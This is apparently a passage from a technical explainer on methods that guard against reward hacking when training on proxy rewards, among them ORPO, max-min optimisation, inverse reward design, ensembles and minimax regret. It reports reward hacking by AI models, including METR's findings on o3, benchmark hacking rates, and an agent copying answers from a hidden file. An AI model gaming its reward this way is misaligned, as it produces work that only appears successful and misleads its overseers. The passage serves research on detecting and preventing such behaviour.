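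The wrong value can leave a policy far below the reference policy's 5.96, as happened with four of the nine policies. Failure at high values makes sense, because training then relies too much on the proxy. Failure at 0.1 is more surprising, since a low value should make training cautious. Training in this task starts from a random policy, so it may never have got close to the reference policy. In traffic, though, training starts from the reference policy, and the policy trained with 0.1 also scored below it, at −1,428 against −1,004. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4, when nothing is known about the correlation.

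In the same search, Liu and colleagues converted each of the nine correlations into a penalty strength for ORPO. This gave strengths from 0.021 to 0.050 in tomato watering, and ORPO's true return was below 1 at all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported returns of 8.61 at a strength of 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05, and ORPO's return in Liu and colleagues' own main comparison was 9.10. A difference this large suggests that the search used different settings from the other runs, so it isn't good evidence that max-min tolerates a poor choice of parameter better than ORPO does.

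## Other ways to represent uncertainty about the reward

Liu and colleagues' uncertainty set requires a reference policy and a value for the correlation. Other methods use different information about the true reward and guard against different errors.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each state | A limit on the proxy's error in each state | Errors within the limits, even all at once | Caution about very unlikely combinations of errors |
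| Inverse reward design | The environment the proxy was written for | Situations missing from that environment | Heavy computation, and avoidance of good surprises |
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Errors on which the models disagree | Training and running every model |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | Human comparisons of responses | Errors caused by too little data | Slow learning of rare behavior |
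| Wasserstein regret optimisation | A limit on the proxy's total error for each prompt | Missing a much better policy | Possible losses relative to the reference policy |

### Separate limits for each state

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the rewards, the environment's rules or both lie in some uncertainty set. Most research assumes the set is rectangular, meaning the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. A program can then find the worst case one state at a time.

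The simplest rectangular set gives each state-action pair its own limit on the proxy's error. In the worst case, every reward is as low as its limit allows, so max-min optimisation is ordinary training on a lowered proxy. If all the limits are equal, every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change, so the three-outcome chatbot still always exploits. Setting a higher limit for exploits alone would prevent this, but the designer would already have to know about the exploit.

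Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that guarding against a rectangular set of rewards is equivalent to training with a penalty on the policy. Suppose that, in each state $s$, the errors on the different actions form a vector of length at most $\alpha_s$. The penalty in that state is then

$$\alpha_s\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|$$

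where the bars denote the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions, so the penalty favors randomness.

It gives the chatbot little protection. Always exploiting and always giving good answers receive the same penalty, and exploiting has the higher proxy reward. A stronger penalty moves the policy toward choosing all three outcomes equally often, but exploits never fall below a third of responses. At that point the true return is −0.33, compared with −0.01 for the reference policy.

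The equivalence also works in the other direction. For the usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the corresponding set contains every reward that satisfies

$$R(s,a)\ \ge\ \tilde R(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

If training makes a response 1,000 times more likely, the KL penalty allows for the proxy overrating it by up to $6.9\beta$. For a response made a million times more likely, the penalty allows for only twice that error. This helps explain why a KL penalty fails when the proxy has enormous errors on rare responses. The set also changes whenever the policy does, so it doesn't describe fixed knowledge about the true reward.

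Replacing the search for a worst case with a penalty saves a lot of computation. On a grid of 25 squares with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues took 54.8 seconds to evaluate one policy when they solved for the worst case at every step, and 0.02 seconds when they used the equivalent penalty.

Rectangular sets can be far too pessimistic. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) studies sets with a single error budget for the whole environment. Suppose a policy divides its time equally among 100 states, and the vector of errors over all states has length at most 1. The policy can lose at most 0.1, which happens when every state's reward is 0.1 too high. But any one state could have an error of 1, so the smallest rectangular set that contains all these possibilities also allows an error of 1 in every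 state at once. Under that set the policy can lose 1. Gadot and colleagues prove that the standard state-by-state calculation gives the answer for this larger set even when the designer specified the smaller one.

With one budget $\alpha$ for the whole environment, the worst-case return is

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\alpha\,\|\mu_\pi\|$$

so the penalty applies to the occupancy measure, as it does in ORPO. To test the difference, Gadot and colleagues trained policies under both kinds of set and evaluated them on 1,000 random rewards whose errors were related across states. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the policies trained with a single budget did better, and their results depended less on the size of the budget.

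This penalty has no reference policy, so it discourages concentrating on a few state-action pairs whether or not they are familiar. Gadot and colleagues note that their results extend to weighted lengths. Weighting each squared error by how often the reference policy visits the state-action pair brings the uncertainty set close to ORPO's. The set then limits reward errors only loosely for behavior that is rare under the reference policy, where designers have the least evidence.

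### Inferring the reward from the proxy's design

A proxy is also evidence about what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behavior in the environment they have in mind. A robot can then infer which true rewards would have made its proxy a sensible choice.

Suppose the true reward of a whole trajectory is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the trajectories that the proxy would produce in the design environment. The probability of a set of weights, given the proxy, is

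$$P(w\mid\text{proxy})\ \propto\ P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$ and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The numerator is large if the resulting behavior is good under $w$. The denominator $Z(w)$ sums the same expression over all the proxies the designer could have chosen, so weights don't become more probable just because every behavior is good under them.

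Their main example is a robot that navigates terrain. The designer expects grass, dirt and a target, and writes a proxy that favors quick routes and avoids grass. After deployment the robot encounters lava. The design environment had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior there, and the proxy carries no information about that weight.

Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and each step reduces the reward by 1. The robot can take a direct route of four steps that crosses one square of lava, or a detour of eight steps.

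| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. Averaging over the possible weights is the same as planning with their mean, so the uncertainty has no effect on its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the posterior and have the robot take the route with the best worst-case reward in that sample, which is the detour here.

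The same method can prevent a kind of reward hacking. In another version of the task, two sensors identify the terrain, and they always agree in the design environment. After deployment, one sensor identifies lava as the target and the other identifies it as grass. A robot that optimises the proxy exactly as written may head for the lava. The inferred distribution includes weights on either sensor, so a cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors identify.

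Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered lava in grid worlds where it covered 5 percent of the squares. Inference with cautious planning made robots enter lava less often, both when they had a direct indicator of lava and when they had only 50 raw measurements of each square. The task was harder when the designer had first trained a classifier on only the other terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

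#### How cautious planning depends on details

The robot can look for the worst weights once for a whole route or separately at each step. The second option uses a rectangular set, which theoretically should be too pessimistic, but it worked substantially better in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this was because the sample of weights was small. When the worst case covers a whole route, a single sampled set of weights has to give every dangerous terrain a low reward. When each step has its own worst case, different samples can do this for different terrains.

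Worst-case planning also requires a point of comparison. Adding a constant to every reward under one set of weights doesn't change which route is best under those weights, but it can change which set of weights counts as the worst. If the designer sets the reward of one option to zero under every set of weights, the robot will choose that option unless some alternative is better under all of them. Liu and colleagues similarly fix the mean reward of the reference policy. Of the points of comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features of behavior in the design environment worked best.

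*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the goal slightly differently, as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible weights. Under either description, the robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar terrain were gold instead of lava, the robot would still take the detour, because the detour would still have the best worst-case reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask designers follow-up questions.

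Inverse reward design would not help with the blocked on-ramp, where average speed fails in the environment the designers wrote it for. The method assumes that the behaviour a proxy produces in its design environment is probably good, so it would treat blocking the ramp as evidence that the designers wanted the ramp blocked. It avoids this mistake only if its model of the designers allows that they expected a weaker agent. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about the design environment. A correlation measured on human driving doesn't depend on that assumption, because it doesn't describe what happens when an agent optimises the proxy.

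### Several reward models

An ensemble represents uncertainty with a few reward models, usually trained on similar data from different random starting points. Training can then use the lowest score any model gives a response, or the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three reward models all score a good answer 1, and they score an exploit 3, 3 and −1. The exploit's average score is 1.67, so training on the average favors it. Its lowest score is −1, so training on the minimum favors the good answer. The variance of its scores is 3.56, so subtracting more than about 0.19 times the variance from the average also favors the good answer. If the third model also scores the exploit 3, the average and the minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero, so all three rules favor the exploit.

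Whether an ensemble of reward models helps depends on why its members make mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 10 percent chance of overrating a particular exploit, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. But if the people who labelled the training data preferred the exploit, all five models will probably overrate it, and adding more models won't help.

Taking the minimum separately for each response is also more pessimistic than max-min optimisation over the models, because the worst-case model can differ between responses, as it can with a rectangular set. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 3. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average score of 1 under either model, but the average of the per-response minimums is −1.

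In recent tests, ensembles have offered modest protection at best. The five-model average that Liu and colleagues tried had the smallest true gain of the methods in their language task. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested an ensemble average with and without a penalty for disagreement, following earlier methods by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. They measured each policy's improvement with a separate, stronger reward model. Improvement peaked during training at 0.94 for the average and 1.00 with the penalty, compared with 1.27 for a standard method with one reward model.

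### Pessimism about preference data

Having too few human comparisons may leave the true reward uncertain. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) addresses this with chi-squared preference optimisation, a modification of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

DPO relies on a relation between rewards and policies. If a policy maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, then the difference in reward between any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt is

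$$r(y)-r(y')=\beta\log L(y)-\beta\log L(y')$$

where $L$ is again the density ratio. The probabilities that the model gives the two responses therefore imply a difference in reward, and DPO adjusts the model until these differences predict the human choices.

The modified method penalises the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. Differentiating the new objective gives the same relation with $L+\log L$ in place of $\log L$. This small change to the training formula matters for responses that seem very good. Suppose one response has a density ratio of 1 and another's estimated reward is $10\beta$ higher. Under DPO's relation, the second response becomes about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with only 8.8 times under the new relation.

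The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi^*$ the designer might have hoped to find. One of the paper's bounds, leaving out further error terms, is

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\hat\pi,R)\ \le\ 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+2\beta C+\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the statistical error in estimating the reward from comparisons, and $C$ measures how well the reference policy covers $\pi^*$. It is the density ratio of $\pi^*$ to the reference policy, averaged under $\pi^*$, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. The second term is the loss from a penalty that restrains the policy, and the third is the loss from a penalty too weak to suppress errors. Setting $\beta=2\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ balances these two terms and makes the whole bound $8\varepsilon\sqrt C$.

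If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that has a probability of 1 percent under the reference policy, $C$ is 100 and the bound is ten times as large as it would be if $\pi^*$ were identical to the reference policy. Since $\varepsilon^2$ is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, removing this tenfold difference takes 100 times as much data. The coverage condition is fairly mild, because the reference policy has to cover only $\pi^*$, not every policy that training might reach.

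This preference optimisation method and ORPO both use the chi-squared divergence, but their guarantees differ. ORPO's guarantee is about how much the learned policy improves on the reference policy when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is known. The guarantee for preference optimisation is about how far the learned policy falls short of a better one, and it assumes that human comparisons are noisy evidence about the true reward. More comparisons reduce the noise, but if people consistently prefer confident errors, the method would learn that preference more accurately as the data grew.

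### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

All the robust methods so far score a policy by its worst-case return. An alternative is its worst-case regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,R)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R)$$

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest.

The argument for using regret is that worst-case return can depend on rewards under which the choice of policy makes little difference. Suppose that policy X earns 1 and policy Y earns 0 under one possible reward, and that X earns 10 and Y earns 100 under another. Max-min optimisation chooses X because its lowest return is 1, compared with 0 for Y. Minimax regret chooses Y because it would earn at most 1 less than X, whereas X could earn 90 less than Y.

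The three-outcome chatbot example shows the risk. Only two rewards fit its correlation of 0.92, and exploits are bad under one and excellent under the other. The table gives gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Share of exploits | Gain if exploits are bad | Gain if exploits are excellent | Regret if bad | Regret if excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
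| Always a good answer | 0% | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0 | 5.56 |
| Best worst-case return | 3.9% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 5.34 |
| Best worst-case regret | 73.5% | −0.46 | 4.81 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Always an exploit | 100% | −0.99 | 6.28 | 2.00 | 0 |

Suppose a fraction $x$ of a policy's responses are exploits and the rest are good answers. Its regret is $2.00x$ if exploits are bad and $5.56(1-x)$ if they are excellent. The minimax-regret policy minimises the larger of these two values by making them equal, which gives $x\approx 0.735$.

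This policy exploits almost three quarters of the time. If exploits are bad, its true return is below the reference policy's, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Minimax regret allows this because it counts a missed gain the same as a loss of equal size. The max-min policy improves on the reference policy whether exploits are bad or excellent, but it misses most of the possible gain if they are excellent.

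The exact shares depend on how the rewards are scaled. Here both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, so a rare outcome can have a very high reward. If each reward instead runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, regret is always 1 minus the return, so minimax regret and max-min return choose the same policy. That policy exploits 44 percent of the time and beats the reference policy even if exploits are bad. The calculation therefore shows what minimax regret does with one uncertainty set under one scaling. It doesn't test the method of Wang and colleagues, which uses a different set.

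### Regret optimisation for language models

Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to training from human feedback. They allow different users to have different rewards, so the unknown is a distribution of reward functions. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the proxy. This distance is the least average change needed to turn one distribution into another. Since expected return depends only on the average reward, the set reduces to the constraint that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the average rewards of all responses add up to at most a budget $\delta$.

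The worst-case regret has a short formula. Suppose the best response under the true reward turns out to be response $i$. The least favorable reward spends the whole budget on raising that response's score by $\delta$. This raises the return of always choosing $i$ by $\delta$, but it raises the policy's return by only $\delta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the policy already gives to $i$. With $\tilde r_i$ for the proxy score of response $i$, the worst-case regret is

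$$\max_i\big(\tilde r_i+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big)-\sum_j\pi_j\tilde r_j$$

Under minimax regret, the best policy gives some probability to responses that score nearly as high as the top one. Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2. Minimax regret gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Max-min return with the same set gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, because it limits the damage from an error in any one response, regardless of which the proxy ranks first. With a very small budget, both methods put all the probability on the top response, and with a very large one, both spread it evenly.

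Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, minimax regret earns a true return at least as high as max-min return does. In the example, if the proxy is exactly right, minimax regret earns 2.75 and max-min return earns 2.5. But when the ranking is correct, choosing the top-ranked response is better than either method and earns 3, so the theorem compares them in a case where neither is needed.

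The ranking is wrong in the three-outcome chatbot, where the proxy scores exploits 3, good answers 1 and poor answers −1. A budget of 4 is just large enough for the set to include the true reward. Minimax regret then gives exploits a probability of 0.75, for a true return of −0.5. Max-min return gives exploits and good answers 0.5 each, for a true return of 0. The set weights errors on rare and common responses equally, so neither method favours good answers over exploits.

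#### The training algorithm

A program can't list every possible response, so the algorithm works with samples. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new method adds a bonus to the proxy score of each response before this comparison:

$$\text{bonus}_i=\delta\,\frac{\exp\big((\tilde r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\tilde r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

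The bonus is largest for responses with a high proxy score and a low current probability, which are most likely to cause regret. The temperature $\tau$ spreads the bonus over several responses. A low temperature comes closer to the exact worst case but makes the estimate from a small sample less stable.

The probability of a complete response is usually too small to use directly, so the program rescales probabilities within each group and adjusts the budget to match. It also increases the budget as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grows, assuming the proxy is less reliable further from that point. The training objective doesn't penalise this divergence. The extra computation is small compared with generating and scoring the responses.

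#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on one reward model, the proxy, and evaluated it with a larger reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7 percent of comparisons between responses. The table gives each method's largest improvement according to the larger reward model, averaged over five runs, and the proxy improvement at the same point.

| Method | Best improvement | Proxy improvement at that point |
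|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, bonus for one response only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Max-min return | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Minimax regret did best, and max-min return with the same kind of set did worse than no robust method. This supports the claim that worst-case return can be too cautious when the set has no reference policy. However, minimax regret's success was partly due to the details of the algorithm, since a simpler version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response did worse than ordinary GRPO.

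The comparison also favors methods that benefit from careful tuning. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to estimate the initial budget and choose the other settings. They reported the best score from each training run, but a designer without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop training. The experiment didn't include ORPO or max-min optimisation over correlated rewards, and none of the training runs had an explicit KL penalty. It therefore provides little evidence about whether minimax regret would improve on the methods that use a reference policy.

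### Regret when the situation is uncertain

Minimax regret has stronger support in a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese anywhere else.

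Ordinary training barely discourages a mouse from always going to the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes and is worth 1, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever such mazes are rarer than the error allowed in training, a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal.

They instead let an adversary choose the mazes in which the agent has the most regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of mazes. Worst-case return would work poorly in place of regret, because an adversary could keep choosing the mazes that have no route to the cheese, and the mouse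 would learn nothing from them.

The guarantee works because the mouse can see which maze it is in. One policy can go to the cheese in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. When the reward is uncertain, the agent can't see which of the possible rewards is true, and every policy may have substantial regret under some of them. For the three-outcome chatbot, the smallest worst-case regret is 1.47 standard deviations.

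Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds and varied how often training mazes revealed the difference between the two goals. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, agents trained in the ordinary way on random mazes learned the right goal only when about 10 percent of the mazes revealed the difference. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent, and some did at lower rates. Training with the most flexible adversary was robust at every positive rate tested, down to 1 in 100,000, when the adversary had the exact best return for each maze.

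Practical regret-based methods have to estimate the best return, and the estimate can be wrong. In a task with keys and chests, one such method used the highest return it had seen so far as its estimate. High returns were hard to reach in the mazes that mattered, so the method underestimated the regret there and did worse than ordinary training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent receives the true reward, even in rare mazes, and leave uncertainty about the reward to future work. In the traffic problem, a regret-based adversary that used average speed as its reward would look for situations in which the cars could go faster. A policy that maximised average speed by blocking the ramp would have zero regret.

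## What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind ORPO and max-min optimisation take the correlation as given, and they apply only to policies that the reference policy covers. They use density ratios, which can often only be estimated during training. They define success as any improvement on the reference policy, and they assume that every step has its own reward with finite variance.

### Knowing the correlation

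Calculating $r$ requires the true reward, which the training process can't observe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method includes a principled way to choose $r$ and suggest two approaches.

One option is to estimate the correlation between the proxy and true rewards from a sample. The designer draws state-action pairs from the reference policy, obtains a true reward for each (from expert judges, for instance) and computes their correlation with the proxy rewards. The standard Fisher z-transformation then gives a confidence interval. With 1,000 pairs and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval is 0.78 to 0.82. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be cautious.

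The lower end is the right one for any policy that raises the proxy. Write $w$ for the exact worst-case gain that max-min optimisation maximises, with $p$ again for the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations. Differentiating the closed form for $w$ gives its slope in $r$:

$$\frac{dw}{dr}=p+\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

The slope is positive if $p$ is positive. A designer who assumes too low a correlation therefore calculates a guarantee below the real one, which the true gain still exceeds, but assuming too high a correlation may lead the designer to calculate a gain that doesn't exist. The table shows this for the three-outcome chatbot, whose actual correlation is 0.92.

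| Policy | Guarantee if $r$ is taken as 0.5 | Guarantee at 0.92 | Guarantee if $r$ is taken as 0.99 | True gain if exploits are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a good answer | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Always an exploit | −6.82 | −0.99 | 1.49 | −0.99 |

Liu and colleagues also propose letting $r$ range between the two ends of the interval. For a policy that raises the proxy, this gives the same answer as using the lower end alone, because the worst case is always at that end. They note that this can fail for a policy that lowers the proxy. But such a policy has a negative guarantee at every positive correlation, so a designer who requires a positive guarantee would never deploy it.

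Assuming a low correlation wasn't safe in the experiments. Max-min policies trained at an assumed correlation of 0.1 had a lower true return than the reference policy in all four simulators (pandemic, glucose, traffic and tomato watering). Across the four simulators and nine assumed correlations, only 13 of 36 policies beat the reference policy, and no single correlation did so in every simulator. Policies trained at the recommended starting values, 0.3 and 0.4, beat it in traffic and tomato watering but not in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic task, their true returns were about −19, compared with −12 for the reference policy.

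This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which shows that the calculated guarantee is valid, not that training will find a policy with a good guarantee. A designer could keep the reference policy unless the new policy's guarantee is positive, but this rule would have rejected the 13 improvements along with the 23 failures, because all 36 max-min policies had negative worst-case scores.

The other suggestion is to apply minimax regret to the correlation itself. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the worst-case return of policy $\pi$ at correlation $r$. The designer would choose the policy that minimises

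$$\max_r\Big(\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big)$$

over the plausible values of $r$. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work, and in the chatbot example it has the weakness that regret had before. If the designer knows only that $r$ is between 0.92 and 1, always exploiting is the best policy at the upper end, so the compromise is to exploit in 51 percent of responses. If exploits are bad, the true return is then −0.02, slightly below the reference policy's −0.01.

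### Exploits too rare to appear in a sample

An estimate from random samples is least reliable when the exploit is rare. If the three-outcome chatbot's reference policy exploits with probability $e$ instead of 1 percent, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{1-3e}{\sqrt{(1+9e)(1+e)}}$$

| Exploit probability under the reference policy | Correlation | Assumed correlation above which always exploiting looks best | Chance that 1,000 responses contain no exploit |
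|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9992 | 0.9998 | 90% |

Always exploiting is equally harmful in every row, with a true return of −1. Both methods still detect this given the exact correlation, because the density ratio grows as the exploit gets rarer. When the exploit's frequency is 1 in 10,000, always exploiting raises the proxy by 3.0 standard deviations, and ORPO's penalty is 4.0. ORPO's best policy then exploits 0.6 percent of the time, and the max-min policy 0.04 percent. But overestimating the correlation by only 0.0006 makes always exploiting the best policy under either objective.

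A designer with 1,000 judged responses would usually do worse than that. Nine times in ten, the sample contains no exploits. The proxy and the true reward agree on every other response, so the sample correlation is exactly 1. At that value, Fisher's formula is undefined because it divides by $1-r$, and ORPO's penalty is zero. The designer would need about 30,000 judged responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit. A training run that starts from the reference policy and generates a million responses would produce many exploits.

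The danger is greatest when a proxy looks nearly perfect, so some ordinary noise in the proxy would help. If noise had limited the sample correlation to 0.95, ORPO's penalty on always exploiting would have been about 31, and an exploit would have needed a proxy score more than 31 standard deviations above average to beat the reference policy.

A designer who sees no exploit in 1,000 responses can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its probability is below 0.3 percent. If the designer also knows that no exploit can have a proxy reward above 3 or a true reward below −1, the correlation for this kind of exploit is at least about 0.976, and a penalty based on that value is large enough. Without such limits, the designer can't calculate a lower bound on the correlation. An exploit that scored 1,000 on the proxy instead of 3, still at 1 in 10,000, would lower the correlation to 0.09, but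 about nine in ten samples of 1,000 responses would contain no exploit and show a perfect correlation.

Computing the proxy usually takes little compute, so the designer can look for exploits by generating 30,000 responses, scoring them all and having people read only the highest-scoring ones. This is more efficient than reading responses at random. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used a similar method on OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its staff inspected runs with anomalously high scores on one set of tasks. In three task families where this turned up hacking, they then examined every run and found far more examples, because many attempts to hack had failed. Another set of tasks capped scores at 1, so METR couldn't use high scores to pick out suspicious runs and had a second model search the outputs instead. Both methods raised many false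 alarms.

Asking the model to look for exploits may also help. In experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for hacks. Adding exploits from a targeted search directly to the sample correlation would overstate how common they are, so the designer has to weight each one by how often the reference policy produces it without being asked.

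None of this helps if the exploit also fools the judges, because finding more such responses then raises the estimated correlation.

### Strategies the reference policy never uses

The correlation puts no limit on rewards where the reference policy never goes, so an exact max-min policy would never go there either. This excludes unknown exploits, but also every good strategy that the reference policy never tries.

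A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it technically covers everything, but a very low probability has nearly the same effect as zero. An example is the excellent one-in-a-million strategy that ORPO's penalty discourages. If always using that strategy would raise the proxy by 3 standard deviations, either method could guarantee an improvement over the reference policy only if the correlation exceeded 0.9999955, which nobody could establish from a realistic sample.

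Liu and colleagues handle unseen behavior in the tomato task by assuming a lowest possible reward, $R_{\min}$. The worst case is the usual score plus $R_{\min}$ times the share of time the policy spends on unseen pairs. If that share is 0.001 percent and $R_{\min}$ is −1,000, unseen behavior lowers the score by at most 0.01. This makes accidental visits tolerable, but everything new still receives the minimum reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to try it.

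A more useful response is for designers to add demonstrations of a new strategy to the reference policy. If the strategy then makes up 1 percent of behavior, a policy that always uses it has a density ratio of 100 instead of infinity. The designers also have to collect true rewards for the demonstrations, because the correlation between proxy and true rewards may have changed.

They could also train in rounds. After each round of cautious training, they would judge a sample of the new policy's behavior, make that policy the reference and estimate the correlation again. If each round made a strategy at most ten times as common, a strategy with a probability of one in a million could become standard after six rounds. Exploits would also become easier to spot as they became more common. With the correct correlation, ORPO's best policy in the 1-in-10,000 example produces about six exploits in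 every 1,000 responses, enough for judges to notice if they can recognise them. Liu and colleagues list the lack of such a loop as a limitation of their method, which fixes the proxy, the reference policy and the correlation before training starts. They suggest using the worst-case rewards to decide where to ask for more feedback.

### Estimating density ratios for rare behavior

Liu and colleagues' error bound for the discriminator averages over the reference policy's visits, so errors on behavior that is rare under that policy hardly affect it. Suppose the reference policy exploits once in 10,000 responses and the current policy exploits 10 percent of the time. The density ratio for exploits is then 1,000. If the discriminator estimates it as 100 and is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.09, but the estimated chi-squared divergence falls from about 101 to 11, and ORPO's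 penalty falls by two thirds.

In principle, too little data should make the discriminator's estimates more conservative. If the reference sample contains no exploits, every exploit in the training data comes from the current policy, and a perfectly trained discriminator would assign each one an infinite ratio. Real networks give far smaller ratios because training ends early and because they give similar outputs to similar inputs. Liu and colleagues describe reliably detecting rare and unseen pairs as an open problem, and suggest looking for ways to update the policy without estimating occupancy.

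For single responses from a language model, the ratio can be computed exactly, but its average must still be estimated from samples. If the policy exploits once in 1,000 responses and each training batch contains 100, about nine in ten batches contain no exploit, and the penalty estimated from them is too low. The policy also receives no reward for the exploit in those batches, so the error does less harm than it would in a one-off check of the finished policy.

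### Whether the reference policy is good enough

A guarantee relative to the reference policy means little if that policy already exploits its tasks, and some current models do so often. In December, the AI security testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a reward hacking benchmark. The lowest rates, all for Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

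If the chatbot's reference policy exploited loopholes at the rates measured in the benchmark, the correlation would be 0.95 at 0.7 percent, 0.50 at 9.5 percent and −0.27 at 62.8 percent. Neither guarantee applies when the correlation is negative. These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmark measures how models behave when a loophole is available, and ordinary training tasks may offer fewer loopholes.

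A designer who removes known exploits from the reference policy's data improves the baseline but loses the evidence that the proxy is flawed. For the chatbot, the correlation becomes 1, so ORPO's penalty coefficient becomes zero. The coverage condition still rules out exploiting, because the density ratio for an exploit is now infinite. But a training program that multiplies the estimated divergence by zero would not enforce that condition. The designer should therefore keep the exploits in the estimate of $r$, or at least set $r$ below 1.

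### Rewards that depend on history or take extreme values

Both methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent submits a correct answer to a programming problem. The designers might value this at 1 if the agent solved the problem and −1 if it had earlier copied the answer from a hidden file. The final step looks the same in both cases, so no function of that step alone can express what they want.

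The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, for example by recording whether the agent has opened the file, so that the reward again depends on single steps. But the discriminator has to receive this record as an input, and someone has to know in advance that it matters. Including the entire history avoids having to choose what to record, but then almost no state occurs twice, which makes density ratios harder to estimate.

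The correlation also requires both rewards to have finite variance. Otherwise, the sample correlation may not converge as the sample grows. The designer can easily ensure finite variance for the proxy by capping it. In the example where the exploit scores 1,000, capping the proxy at 3 raises the correlation from 0.09 to 0.9992.

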